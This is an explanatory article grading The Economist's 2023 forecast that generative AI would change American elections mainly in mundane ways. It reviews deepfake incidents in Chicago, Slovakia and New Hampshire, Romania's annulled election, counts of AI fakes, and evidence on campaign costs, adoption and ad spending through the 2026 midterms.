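# The Economist's 2023 forecast of how AI would change American elections

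## What did The Economist predict, and how can the prediction be graded?

"AI will change American elections, but not in the obvious way" appeared in The Economist, a British weekly, at the end of August 2023, about fourteen months before the presidential election. It mentions an event of August 29th, so it was published no earlier than that. The article is about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a written request. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such software famous, had been public for nine months, and much of the commentary on AI and elections in that time was about deception, through faked recordings of candidates and propaganda from foreigners who no longer needed good English. The Economist was less alarmed. It expected fakes to appear but matter little, and it expected AI to give campaigns real but dull help with work they were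 already doing.

The Economist's forecast was less specific than the common summary that AI would make campaigning cheap, and the difference affects the forecast's grade.

### The argument

The article opens in Chicago. On February 27th 2023, the day before the first round of the city's mayoral election, a Twitter account named Chicago Lakefront News posted a picture of the candidate Paul Vallas with a recording of what sounded like his voice. The speaker recalled a time when a policeman could kill 17 or 18 people and nobody would "bat an eye", and went on to call for "refunding" the police. Vallas had said none of it. The recording was a deepfake: AI-made audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who reviewed the clip for CBS News' *Vallas campaign condemns deepfake video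 posted to Twitter*, thought the audio "pretty well made" and said that once a model has learned a voice, new fakes take minutes. The post drew thousands of views before it vanished. (CBS credits Twitter with taking it down; Kahn (2023), in Fortune's *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech...*, has the account deleting it.)

By Kahn's account, the general view is that the recording had no significant influence on the election, and the vote counts fit that. Vallas came first in the next day's round, with 33% of the vote, so any harm was too small to keep him out of the runoff. Five weeks later he lost that runoff to Brandon Johnson by 26,448 votes. To explain the loss, the recording would have had to switch more than 13,000 voters from Vallas to Johnson, or keep twice as many Vallas voters at home. That seems unlikely for a post that had views in the thousands and that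 the Vallas campaign had denounced the same day.

After describing this scare, The Economist turned to people who build technology for campaigns and found them unworried. A similar group of technologists explained that attitude in The Information. After digital work on hundreds of campaigns, they expected AI's effect to be "more nuanced than many people predict". The Economist then cited Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who said that no deepfake had yet made a difference. His remark was about the past, and in August 2023 there was little experience to draw on.

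So the forecast depends mostly on the next step, that voters are hard to persuade. The Economist cited research on persuasion in support of what political scientists call the minimal-effects hypothesis, the finding that most campaign messages change almost no votes in general elections. If a professional ad campaign persuades almost no one, a faked clip is unlikely to do much better.

This inference is reasonable, but it overlooks that a fake can change the result of a close enough race even when voters are very hard to persuade. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Kahn in April 2023 that studies conflict on whether false stories persuade anyone, but that even marginal effects could be decisive in a close election. Brookings' *How AI will transform the 2024 elections* makes a similar argument, that the presidency might come down to tens of thousands of voters in a few states.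 The research on persuasion makes a decisive fake unlikely in any one contest, but it cannot rule one out across the thousands of contests that Americans hold.

The Economist concluded that AI's impact would be "largely mundane", but it allowed for one harm, that AI would leave voters more mistrustful.

### What the article does and does not claim about cost

The article's only figure for savings comes from Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) and concerns influence operations, not ordinary campaigns. An influence operation is a covert, organised effort, often by a foreign state, to sway public opinion through fake accounts or planted content. An operation that pays writers to fill fake accounts has a very different budget from a congressional campaign, so we can infer little about savings in one from savings in the other.

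The Economist described how AI would help campaigns but left readers to infer the savings. Staff would finish daily tasks faster, fundraising emails would improve, and software would score ad scripts. Candidates in down-ballot races (contests for lower offices, such as a state legislature or a mayoralty, usually with small budgets) would get text for their websites. These uses are all part of campaign operations, the routine work of a campaign, which here includes data analysis and contact with voters. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) define campaign operations more narrowly in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. They put the search for likely supporters, message testing and personalised appeals in a separate category, voter outreach, and deception in a third. The Economist's term "mundane" covers both campaign operations and voter outreach.

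Readers understandably took this to mean cheaper campaigns, since AI tools were already saving staff time. *Waiting for AI to Transform Politics?*, published in The Connector that August, described Quiller, a tool for drafting Democratic fundraising emails, as the only political product on the market built explicitly on generative AI. A good email takes a person about an hour. Quiller produced drafts in 15 to 30 seconds, and by early July at least 40 campaigns were using it, according to its founder, Mike Nellis. Whether this makes a campaign cheaper depends on what staff do with the time saved; they may well spend it on more emails.

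It also depends on which cost is meant. Production cost is the cost of making a message, and placement cost is the cost of putting it in front of voters through airtime, ad space or postage. Generative AI directly affects only production cost. A campaign that spends most of its money on airtime could therefore use AI for every word and image and see little change in its total bill. The Economist did not separate the two costs, and it never explicitly said that cheap campaigning would be AI's main effect.

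### The other forecasts of 2023

The Economist was responding to alarm from prominent people. In June 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because of AI, and complained that social media companies were shrinking their safety teams just as the fakes arrived (Fox Business, *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*). *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (Axios, 2023) reports that at a conference in Aspen the same month, he predicted that every side, down to the grassroots groups, would use generative AI "to do harm to their opponents". *Sam Altman Fears AI's Effect on Elections* (Dupré) quotes an August post by Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He was nervous about "personalized 1:1 persuasion" combined with high-quality generated media, "at least until everyone gets used to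 it". Less than three weeks before The Economist's article, The Observer ran Naughton's column *A tsunami of AI misinformation will shape next year's knife-edge elections* (2023).

Schmidt and Naughton worried about a flood of false material. So did Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, who told Kahn that the danger lay in the speed and scale at which anyone could now produce lies in fluent prose. Altman worried instead about a machine that talks to each voter separately and is good at persuading them. Evidence that voters aren't swayed by fake videos would weaken the case for the first worry but have little effect on the case for Altman's.

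The prediction that AI would make campaigns cheaper was not new either. In April, Sanders and Schneier (2023) predicted more AI-made political advertising in *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot*, an article in The Atlantic, and the magazine's subheading said AI would "completely change the nature of campaigning". That spring, Russell Berman interviewed Martin Kurucz for the same magazine. Kurucz, whose firm, Sterling Data, finds donors for Democrats, called AI "a great equalizer" and said it had let the firm cut its prices by nearly half. In July, Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper and a Lot More Dangerous* (2023), which also ran in Government Technology as *How AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper, More Dangerous*, quoted Kurucz as saying that AI could, in the best case, make campaigns "a lot cheaper". The reporters also found that consultants for presidential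 and Senate candidates planned to offer smaller campaigns more services at a lower price. Bloomberg stated the forecast of cheaper campaigning more plainly than The Economist did.

The Connector replied to Kurucz, "Yes, and I can flap my hands and fly to the moon." The better objection in that piece is about definitions. Sterling's price cut came from software that ranks likely donors, which the firm was already using in 2022, before ChatGPT's public release could have had much effect. The software was ordinary machine learning under a fashionable name, so its effect on prices is poor evidence about generative AI.

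Some commentators doubted the alarm. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told Kahn in April that people had already written so much misinformation by hand in 2016 and 2020 that language models might make no noticeable difference. He did worry about cloned voices, and could imagine a scandalous "private" recording surfacing at a key moment. The Economist's companion editorial, *How worried should you be about AI disrupting elections?*, was also skeptical. It began with the long history of political lying, including fake telegrams from the surgeon-general during the Spanish flu. According to the summary under its title, disinformation would become easier to produce, but it "matters less than you might think".

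The Economist's August article mostly added a ranking, placing the routine uses of AI above the threat of misinformation. Bloomberg's reporters had seen the same uses but called the threat of misinformation "even more ominous", in effect ranking it higher.

### Six claims that can be checked

The Economist attached no probabilities to its forecast and named no measure or deadline, so anyone grading it has to supply them. November 2024 is the natural first deadline, since that was the election most people were writing about. The November 2026 midterms are a fair second deadline for the claims about habits and costs, because those changes take longer to appear. Elections abroad can provide evidence of how fakes affect voters, though the forecast was about America.

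1. Some contests in 2024 will see AI fakes. One authenticated case settles this, and a year without any would refute it. It was a very safe bet. Chicago had already happened, and in June 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had put out AI-made pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci. A correct call here earns little credit.

2. No fake will decide a contest. Against this would count a fake that reached many voters shortly before the vote, in a race with a margin smaller than the number of votes it plausibly moved, preferably with polling from before and after. A loser's own word is weak evidence. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who blamed a deepfake ad as one reason for his defeat, and he may be right, but losing candidates blame many things. Support for the claim can only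 build up slowly, contest by contest. The awkward part is that small local races, where a few hundred votes can be enough, are also the ones that researchers and reporters watch least.

3. AI's main use will be routine campaign work. "Main" could refer to the number of campaigns, the hours of work, the money or the amount of content, and these need not agree. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran an AI detector over websites, posts on X and emails from a dataset of 12,977 candidates, which is about the best way to see the published part. It misses donor lists, internal memos and anything staff rewrote thoroughly. Spending records do not fill the gap, because campaigns can report AI software together with other tools and free tools leave no entry at all. The claim would fail if deception turned out to be what campaigns chiefly used AI for. Openly artificial attack ads are the hard case. The Republican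 National Committee's ad of April 2023, with its invented scenes of a second Biden term, carried a label in tiny type reading "Built entirely with AI imagery". It deceived few people about its origin, and it was hardly office work.

4. AI will cut the cost of making political content. The Economist said this outright only of influence operations; for campaigns it is a reading of "faster". The evidence to look for is vendors' prices, staff hours and production invoices, with and without AI, for work of the same quality. Total campaign spending is the wrong measure, because placement cost and the stakes of the race can push it up while production gets cheaper. The starting price matters as well. For 39 deceptive items, Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* gives estimates of what similar content would have cost without AI, and in each case the answer was a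 few hundred dollars at most. There was not much there to save.

5. Voters will stay hard to persuade. Randomised experiments are the test: show some voters a message, show others nothing or something irrelevant, and compare their choices, ideally weeks later and during a real campaign. The claim is in trouble if AI-written messages, or conversations with a chatbot of the kind Altman had in mind, move votes clearly more than ordinary campaign material does. An effect that appears in a survey and fades by election day would be a much smaller problem for it.

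6. AI will make voters more mistrustful. On this The Economist and the alarmists agreed; Schmidt's version was that "you can't trust anything that you see or hear". Falling trust in surveys would fit the claim without proving it, since trust can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and a year of frightening headlines about deepfakes could lower it even if hardly anyone met one. Experiments can separate the causes better. In June 2024 Jungherr and colleagues told some of 1,985 Americans about deceptive uses of AI, others about its use in operations or outreach, and a control group nothing, and then compared their attitudes. A design like that isolates the effect of hearing about AI in politics. It does not show how much of this people hear in an ordinary election year, and for that one still needs the surveys.

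## Did AI fakes decide any election in 2024?

Nobody has shown that an AI fake decided an election in 2024. People who argue otherwise usually cite a recording that circulated in Slovakia in September 2023, a robocall in New Hampshire in January 2024, or the Romanian presidential election that the country's Constitutional Court annulled in December 2024. The Slovak recording is the strongest candidate, but judging by the numbers, even it is unlikely to have changed the result.

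### The Slovak recording

On September 28th 2023, two days before Slovaks elected a new parliament, a video spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to a journalist, Monika Tódová, about rigging the election. The conversation never took place. The video was a still picture with a soundtrack so poor that it came with subtitles. Šimečka's party lost to that of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. The Times asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes".

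Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the video spread. Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it just after noon to his Telegram channel, where about 13,000 people saw it. Around three o'clock Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, put it on Facebook, where his posts got some 50,000 views. Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, put the total across platforms at over 100,000. Slovakia restricts media discussion of the election in the last days before a vote, which should have made the fake harder to rebut. But the police issued a warning an hour after Marček's post, and AFP published a debunking before ten that night.

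Fico's party, Smer, won about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%, a gap of nearly 150,000 votes. The video would have had to move about 74,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to produce that gap, which is most of its known audience even if every view came from a different person. Many of those viewers presumably already followed pro-Kremlin politicians and were never going to vote for Šimečka. Slovakia allocates seats in proportion to votes, and Fico's coalition had a small majority, so a smaller shift could have mattered, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

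Some of the suspicion came from exit polls, which had put Šimečka ahead. But exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so any effect of the recording was already in the answers and cannot explain the gap between the polls and the count. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to talk to them. They also describe an electorate that was already receptive to Fico's message without AI. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and many were tired of the war in neighbouring Ukraine.

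De Nadal and Jančárik don't rule out that the recording had an effect, though. Researchers can't see much of what circulates on Telegram and private messaging apps, so the recording may have had more views than are known, and prominent politicians lent it credibility by sharing it. Over half of Slovaks already believed false stories about election manipulation. The recording may have strengthened some of those beliefs, but no one measured whether it did.

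### The Biden robocall

On the evening of January 21st 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. After one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", the voice urged them to "save your vote for the November election", though voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the federal agency that regulates phone calls, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and had a calling firm place 9,581 calls. He chose the caller ID so that the calls seemed to come from a former state party chair who was helping to run the campaign to write in Biden's name.

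Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, made the audio with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. He said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him*. Kramer paid him $150.

The calls did not decide the primary. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won with 79,100 write-in votes to 24,377 for Dean Phillips. Even if each of the 9,581 calls had kept a different Phillips supporter at home, Phillips would still have lost by about 45,000 votes.

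Some people were probably fooled. That evening the former party chair returned a call from a stranger, who explained that she had heard from President Biden and wanted to come off the list. But the three voters who later sued Kramer all recognised the call as fake and all voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), though three plaintiffs are too few to show how most recipients reacted.

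Kramer has faced little punishment in practice. The FCC fined him $6 million, charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls that its staff had verified and then doubling the total. New Hampshire also prosecuted him, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, half of them felony counts of voter suppression. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that he had meant the call as a warning about AI, according to Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer told reporters he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for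 $1 million.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled poorly, led the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24th 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. On December 6th, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It cited, among other reasons, the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". That phrase makes the case sound like the AI interference people had feared.

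The details of the ruling are about other things. As Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, summarises it, the judges objected to campaign material without the required labels, to the misuse of social media algorithms, and to a candidate who had declared a campaign budget of zero. No AI fake appears in that summary, nor in the longer account of the ruling in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). (Georgescu had asked the European court to intervene. It found his complaints inadmissible, mainly because the right he relied on covers elections to a legislature, so it never weighed the evidence of manipulation.)

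The intelligence behind the ruling was mostly about TikTok. *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania's Far-Right Candidate* (Šlerka and Stănoiu, 2024) reports that declassified documents described a coordinated campaign of more than 25,000 accounts and $381,000 in payments. According to VSquare, TikTok later reported deleting a network of 27,217 fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu and the party AUR. The accounts had 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three each on average, so they were probably meant to make the platform's algorithm treat his videos as popular.

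A recommendation algorithm is a kind of AI, so the judges' wording was defensible. But The Economist's forecast was about generative AI, not software that picks which videos people see. The operators may have used chatbots to write comments, but neither summary of the ruling cites evidence that they did. Covert online promotion may well have changed Romania's election, but we can learn little about deepfakes from it.

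Fakes have kept appearing since 2024. In Canada's 2025 election, most of them reached small audiences, and the accounts that posted the most had few followers, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025). In October 2025, on the eve of Ireland's presidential vote, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race. She won with more than 60% of the vote. Information Security Buzz includes the video in a list of such incidents.

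### How many fakes were there?

In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in WIRED's tracker of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39, or 39 of 74 without the four financial scams, which they preferred to exclude. Campaigning was the most common non-deceptive use, with 22 cases, 19 of which seemed intended to improve campaign material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages that an AI clone of his voice read to voters.

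The other 39 entries were deceptive but would have cost little to replicate without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan include the Biden robocall among them because Kramer could have hired an impersonator to read a fixed script.

Cheap fakes, made with ordinary editing or real footage from another event, were far more common than AI fakes. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, catalogued nearly 1,000 false claims about the 2024 election and found generative AI in about 6% of them and cheap fakes seven times as often. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by Rahul Gandhi, an opposition leader, so that he seemed to predict victory for his rival, Narendra Modi. The Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 viral AI items across the British, French and EU elections.

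These counts are good evidence against the predicted flood, but they don't measure the effect on votes. A fake with a million views counts the same as one with fifty. WIRED's list is built on news reports, so it includes only what reporters noticed, and its even split may not hold for AI use in general. The price of replacing each fake by hand is also a poor guide to the savings for an operation that needs thousands of messages in several languages, where AI might save much more.

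### Why creators held back

By 2024 almost anyone could clone a politician's voice, so the shortage of deceptive fakes needs explaining. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 national elections. Those interviewed in India included fact-checkers, journalists and people who make political content for a living, such as consultants, influencers and advertisers.

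The makers wanted to persuade people and found they could do so without fooling anyone. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said of one AI image, "We purposefully made it more cartoony." Viewers could see that it was artificial and still took in the message. Daepp and colleagues call flattering, openly artificial images like this "soft fakes", and openly artificial mockery "deep roasts". They call AI content that the candidate has approved, such as a speech dubbed into another language, an "auth fake". They reserve "deepfake" for hostile content that hides its use of AI, and they saw relatively little of it.

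Fear of the law was one reason. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who ran an AI company, stopped making such content for a while after a fake of a Bollywood actress became national news and Modi said deepfakes should be banned. He later put visible watermarks on his work. Reputation also mattered. Balram Vishwakarma, who had built a marketing business on a popular Instagram page, said his industry was small and he would get no more work if people learned he had done something shady. Even a small loss of anonymity seems to have deterred people. When ElevenLabs began charging $1 a month, Indian fact-checkers saw use of its software drop because paying customers could be identified.

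This evidence is limited because professionals who talk to researchers have good reason to describe themselves as careful, and because the researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan. But Kramer's behaviour fits the pattern. According to Carpenter, he believed nobody could trace the robocall, and he said nothing publicly until Carpenter went to the press. If creators hold back because they might be caught, Kramer's acquittal and unpaid fine may embolden others.

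Kapoor and Narayanan explain the shortage differently, arguing that distribution is the bottleneck and that people who want political falsehoods already have plenty. Daepp and colleagues reply that a campaign with money can buy distribution by paying influencers and content farms or by messaging voters directly. They attribute the shortage mostly to the law and concern for reputation, neither of which does much to restrain an anonymous account or a foreign state.

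Influence operations are therefore where one would expect AI to have helped deceivers most, and Taiwan offers some support for that. Fact-checkers and officials there described operators who used AI to reword one message many times, so that posts from a single source seemed to come from many people. A burst of such posts followed a government alert whose English version mistakenly called a Chinese satellite a missile. AI-made news presenters multiplied on YouTube just before the vote. AI also helped operators fix clumsy conversions from the mainland's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones, which had long exposed foreign operations. These uses are much closer to the saving in influence operations that The Economist put a figure on than to the faked scandals that dominated the headlines. Still, the interviews cover only what defenders saw and don't show whether it changed votes.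 Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing least wanted, won the election.

The Slovak case is less clear. On the day the Šimečka recording appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused America of trying to fix the election for his party. Kőváry Sólymos reports that a Slovak interior ministry official noted the similarity but said he could not prove a connection.

### Absence of evidence

The best objection to this reassurance comes from researchers at New York University who tried to collect the evidence and mostly failed. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes their months of work on an archive of political AI content, with a special interest in down-ballot races. They worked with the main American association of political consultants, but few consultants contributed anything, so research assistants scrolled through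 Meta's and Google's ad libraries looking for the label "digitally created". They had to do this by hand because the companies leave the label out of the data that researchers can download. The final archive contained 71 examples.

Brennen and colleagues conclude that nobody has enough data to say how AI affected elections in 2024. They agree that the direst predictions did not come true, but they think it rash to declare that "political misinformation is not an AI problem", which is nearly the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay.

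Kapoor and Narayanan anticipated part of this. They admit that WIRED's list may have many gaps, but answer that other trackers found similarly few cases. The German Marshall Fund's list, for instance, had 133. But if several trackers rely on the same news coverage, they will miss the same cases, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring. The count also depends on what a tracker includes. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a large database at Purdue University that at first left out recordings without pictures, on the grounds that people more readily believe what they see. That initial rule would have excluded the most famous American fake of the election, a phone call made a few months later.

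The objection is strong against claims about how much AI content there was, but weaker against the claim that no fake decided a national election. A fake seen by enough people to swing a presidency would be hard to miss, and the losing side would have good reason to publicise it. That reasoning does not cover small local races that few reporters watch, or messages that spread only in private group chats.

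Nobody has shown that an AI fake decided an election, but the evidence doesn't establish that the fakes had no effect. The League of Women Voters had to spend staff time reassuring New Hampshire voters that voting in the primary would not stop them from voting in November, and tens of thousands of Slovaks watched a fake in which a candidate appeared to plot fraud. Some of these voters may have stayed home or changed their minds. Walker and colleagues point out that the effect of one fake is hard to isolate because voters see many other messages during a campaign, including rebuttals. This part of The Economist's forecast requires only that no fake has been shown to be decisive.

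## Did AI make campaigning cheaper?

AI made some campaign messages cheaper to produce, but there is no sign that it made campaigns cheaper overall. The best evidence of savings is about staff time, and most of it comes from groups that promote AI in politics.

### The saving that The Economist cited

The Economist's figure for savings comes from *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, in which Musser modelled an operation that fills social media with short posts. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from press reports on Russian propaganda outfits. Under these assumptions, a human-written post costs about 44 cents on average.

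With AI, that person reviews drafts instead of writing posts. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, each draft costs about 9 cents in labour and 1 cent in computing. If a quarter of the drafts are unusable, the operation pays for four drafts to get three posts, so each post costs about 13 cents. Musser did not know how much faster reviewing would be, so he averaged over speeds from two to ten times and got a saving of just over two-thirds. That cuts the cost of a post from 44 cents to about 14, which saves the operation a little more than $3m over ten million posts.

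The model covers only the cost of writing. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts can cost more than producing the content, and AI-written text does not remove that cost.

American campaigns pay their writers more than Russian propagandists do, so each hour saved is worth more, but they write far fewer messages. If a campaign sends 300 fundraising emails and each takes an hour to write at $30 an hour, the writing costs $9,000. Cutting that by two-thirds would save $6,000, which matters in a state legislative race but hardly at all in a U.S. Senate race.

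### Fundraising emails and ads

The most specific figures for ordinary campaigns come from Virginia's 2023 elections. Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) describes two rounds of tests run there by Tech for Campaigns, a group that works to elect Democrats. In July the group sent two versions of an email across 16 campaigns, one written by people alone and one written with help from Google's chatbot, Bard. From late September until election day it ran the same test on 25 emails with ChatGPT, across four campaigns for the state House. A person reviewed and edited everything the chatbots drafted. The emails written with Bard raised 3.5 times as much per hour of work as those written by people alone, and the emails written with ChatGPT raised 4.4 times as much.

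Dollars per hour can rise because donors give more or because staff work less. Axios does not separate the two, so the first result doesn't mean that donors gave 3.5 times as much. If both versions raised the same amount, the first result would mean that staff needed 1/3.5 of the hours, or 71% less time, and the second would mean 77% less.

Tech for Campaigns, which wanted Democrats to adopt AI, later reported a much smaller gain. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025), the group said AI cut the time spent drafting fundraising appeals by one-third in the 2024 cycle. If the appeals raised the same amount, that would be only 1.5 times as many dollars per hour. The later figure is probably the better guide because it covers a whole cycle rather than a short trial, though it also comes from the group itself.

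Higher Ground Labs, which funds technology for Democratic campaigns, made bigger claims. Its *2024 Progressive AI Lab Report* credits the tools the group supported with saving 21,000 hours and $16m. If the saved hours accounted for all the money, each would have been worth about $760, so most of the money must have come from something else. The report gives no breakdown. In an example that is easier to interpret, Patti Green, a candidate for mayor of Bowling Green, Kentucky, raised $22.22 for every minute spent with Quiller, the email-drafting tool, against $8.33 without it. Higher Ground Labs chose that example, so it may not be typical.

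The same funder reported a more mixed result for ads. In August 2024 it asked agencies to make 15 short video and image ads about abortion, with some teams using much more AI than others, to test whether AI could save time and money without making the ads less persuasive. Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) answered "Yes, but not always." Teams that knew the tools well saved resources, but other teams could not count on savings. The result is fairly credible because an organisation that invests in these tools had little reason to understate the savings.

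### How many campaigns used it

Campaigns get these savings only if they use the tools, and in 2024 many barely did. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined material that candidates put out from 2023 to 2025 and flagged 7.6% of text samples and 6.1% of images as AI-made. The share was only 3.7% for emails, the product vendors were promoting most.

In races for state legislatures and the U.S. House, the amount of AI content did not rise significantly from 2023 to 2024, but it rose in 2025. In mayoral races, it rose in 2024 and did not change significantly the year after. So legislative candidates do not seem to have taken up AI in 2024, the election year people had worried about. The comparison is rough because few seats are up for election in odd years, and the only U.S. House contests in 2025 were special elections.

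The Economist expected down-ballot candidates to be keen users, and Kurucz had called AI "a great equalizer". Incumbents' material contained about 20% less AI content than challengers' did, which gives this some support. But candidates for Congress used about 16% more than candidates for state legislatures, and well-funded campaigns used slightly more than poor ones. All these differences are between small amounts, and they give no reason to think that the campaigns least able to afford staff accounted for most of the AI use.

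The detectors behind these numbers are imperfect, and the image figure deserves little weight. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures labelled by other researchers, half of them AI-made. Judging by the error rates they report, it missed about a third of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the rest. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1% of a campaign's pictures even if none were AI-made. It may have done better on real campaign material, but its accuracy there is unknown.

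The text detector, by contrast, misses some AI use, including internal work and very short posts, and it may also miss text that staff wrote and then polished with AI. Among 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, 48% had no published content that either detector flagged. Their most common purchases were tools for texting voters, phoning donors, correcting grammar and transcribing meetings, and only four candidates had paid for software that makes images or other media. This is good evidence for The Economist's view that AI's role would be mundane.

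Surveys of consultants suggest much heavier use. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), from the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), reports that 83% of 213 members said in March 2026 that they used AI for work at least once a week. A Microsoft-sponsored AAPC survey found 59% in spring 2025. Consultants who like AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it, but that applies to both years, so it doesn't explain the rise.

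The surveys and the detectors measure different things. A consultant who uses a chatbot every day to summarise research and draft client proposals counts as a heavy user in the surveys, but voters never see that work. Consultants found these uses among the most valuable in 2026, ahead of writing fundraising copy or making videos. Only 9% of consultants surveyed in 2025 said AI had played a very significant role in the 2024 campaigns.

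The R Street Institute, a think tank, also concluded after the vote that campaigns had been slow to use AI. It suggested that labelling rules, which differed from state to state, may have deterred some campaigns (*AI and the 2024 Election Part III*). The candidates' own material provides only weak evidence for this. Gueorguieva and colleagues found slightly less AI content from federal candidates in states with such laws, but no overall difference once they included state and local races.

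AI companies' own rules could also have slowed campaigns' adoption of AI. In January 2024 OpenAI announced that organisations could not use its tools for campaigning, and Anthropic did not allow it either. Tech for Campaigns called OpenAI's decision "disappointing" and said campaigns could still turn to Google or to open-source models. Schneier and Sanders (2024) judged in *The apocalypse that wasn’t* that the bans made little difference because OpenAI enforced its own so poorly. The bans may have deterred cautious organisations, but campaigns still used ChatGPT. It was by far the most popular AI tool among consultants in 2025, and 14 of the 129 candidates with AI expenses openly reported paying OpenAI.

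### Where the savings went

Campaigns used AI for some work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. The clearest examples come from abroad, and Schneier and Sanders describe several. Narendra Modi used AI to translate speeches for Indians who speak other languages. Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, gave speeches from prison through a clone of his voice. Takahiro Anno, a little-known independent who came fifth of 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo, used an AI avatar to answer 8,600 questions from voters.

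Anno would have needed about 700 hours to answer all the questions himself, at five minutes each. The avatar did not save him that much time, because without it most of the questions would have gone unanswered. AI let him do more campaigning with his money, but his accounts would show no fall in spending.

American campaign spending did not obviously fall either. The Economist put spending on the 2020 election at about $14bn. *2024 Campaign Tech & Digital Spending* (McKenna, 2026) gives $15.9bn for federal races in 2024, a record in cash terms. Consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the two elections, so the total fell slightly in real terms. But AI can hardly have been the cause, because so few campaigns were making much use of it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Tools Speed Up Campaign Work, Yet Skepticism Slows Adoption* (2024) reported that candidates and committees had spent "millions of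 dollars" on AI products by August 2024, which is a tiny share of the total.

AI was common by 2026, but spending on ads still rose. Advertisers spent more than $12bn in the 2025–26 cycle, the first time that spending in a midterm cycle exceeded spending in a presidential one, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026), which uses data from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact.

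One reason is that AI does not lower the cost of placing ads. McKenna's figures for 2024 include over $5bn for television and radio and $1.9bn for online ads. Even without postage, these add up to more than two-fifths of the $15.9bn.

Competition is probably the bigger reason that total spending could stay the same or rise even if production costs fell sharply. A campaign has little use for money after election day, so it spends what it saves on reaching more voters, and its opponent does the same. Better fundraising tools push spending up further because they help campaigns raise more money per hour.

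### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle. It began publishing regular counts in May 2026, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and updated them in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By October 11th the total had passed $137m, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

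| Count in 2026 | AI-made ads | Spending | Average per ad | Ads from Republican side | Ads that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7m | $600,000 | 70% | 48% |
| September | 164 | just under $80m | $490,000 | 80% | 31% |
| October | 220 | over $137m | $620,000 | 81% | 27% |

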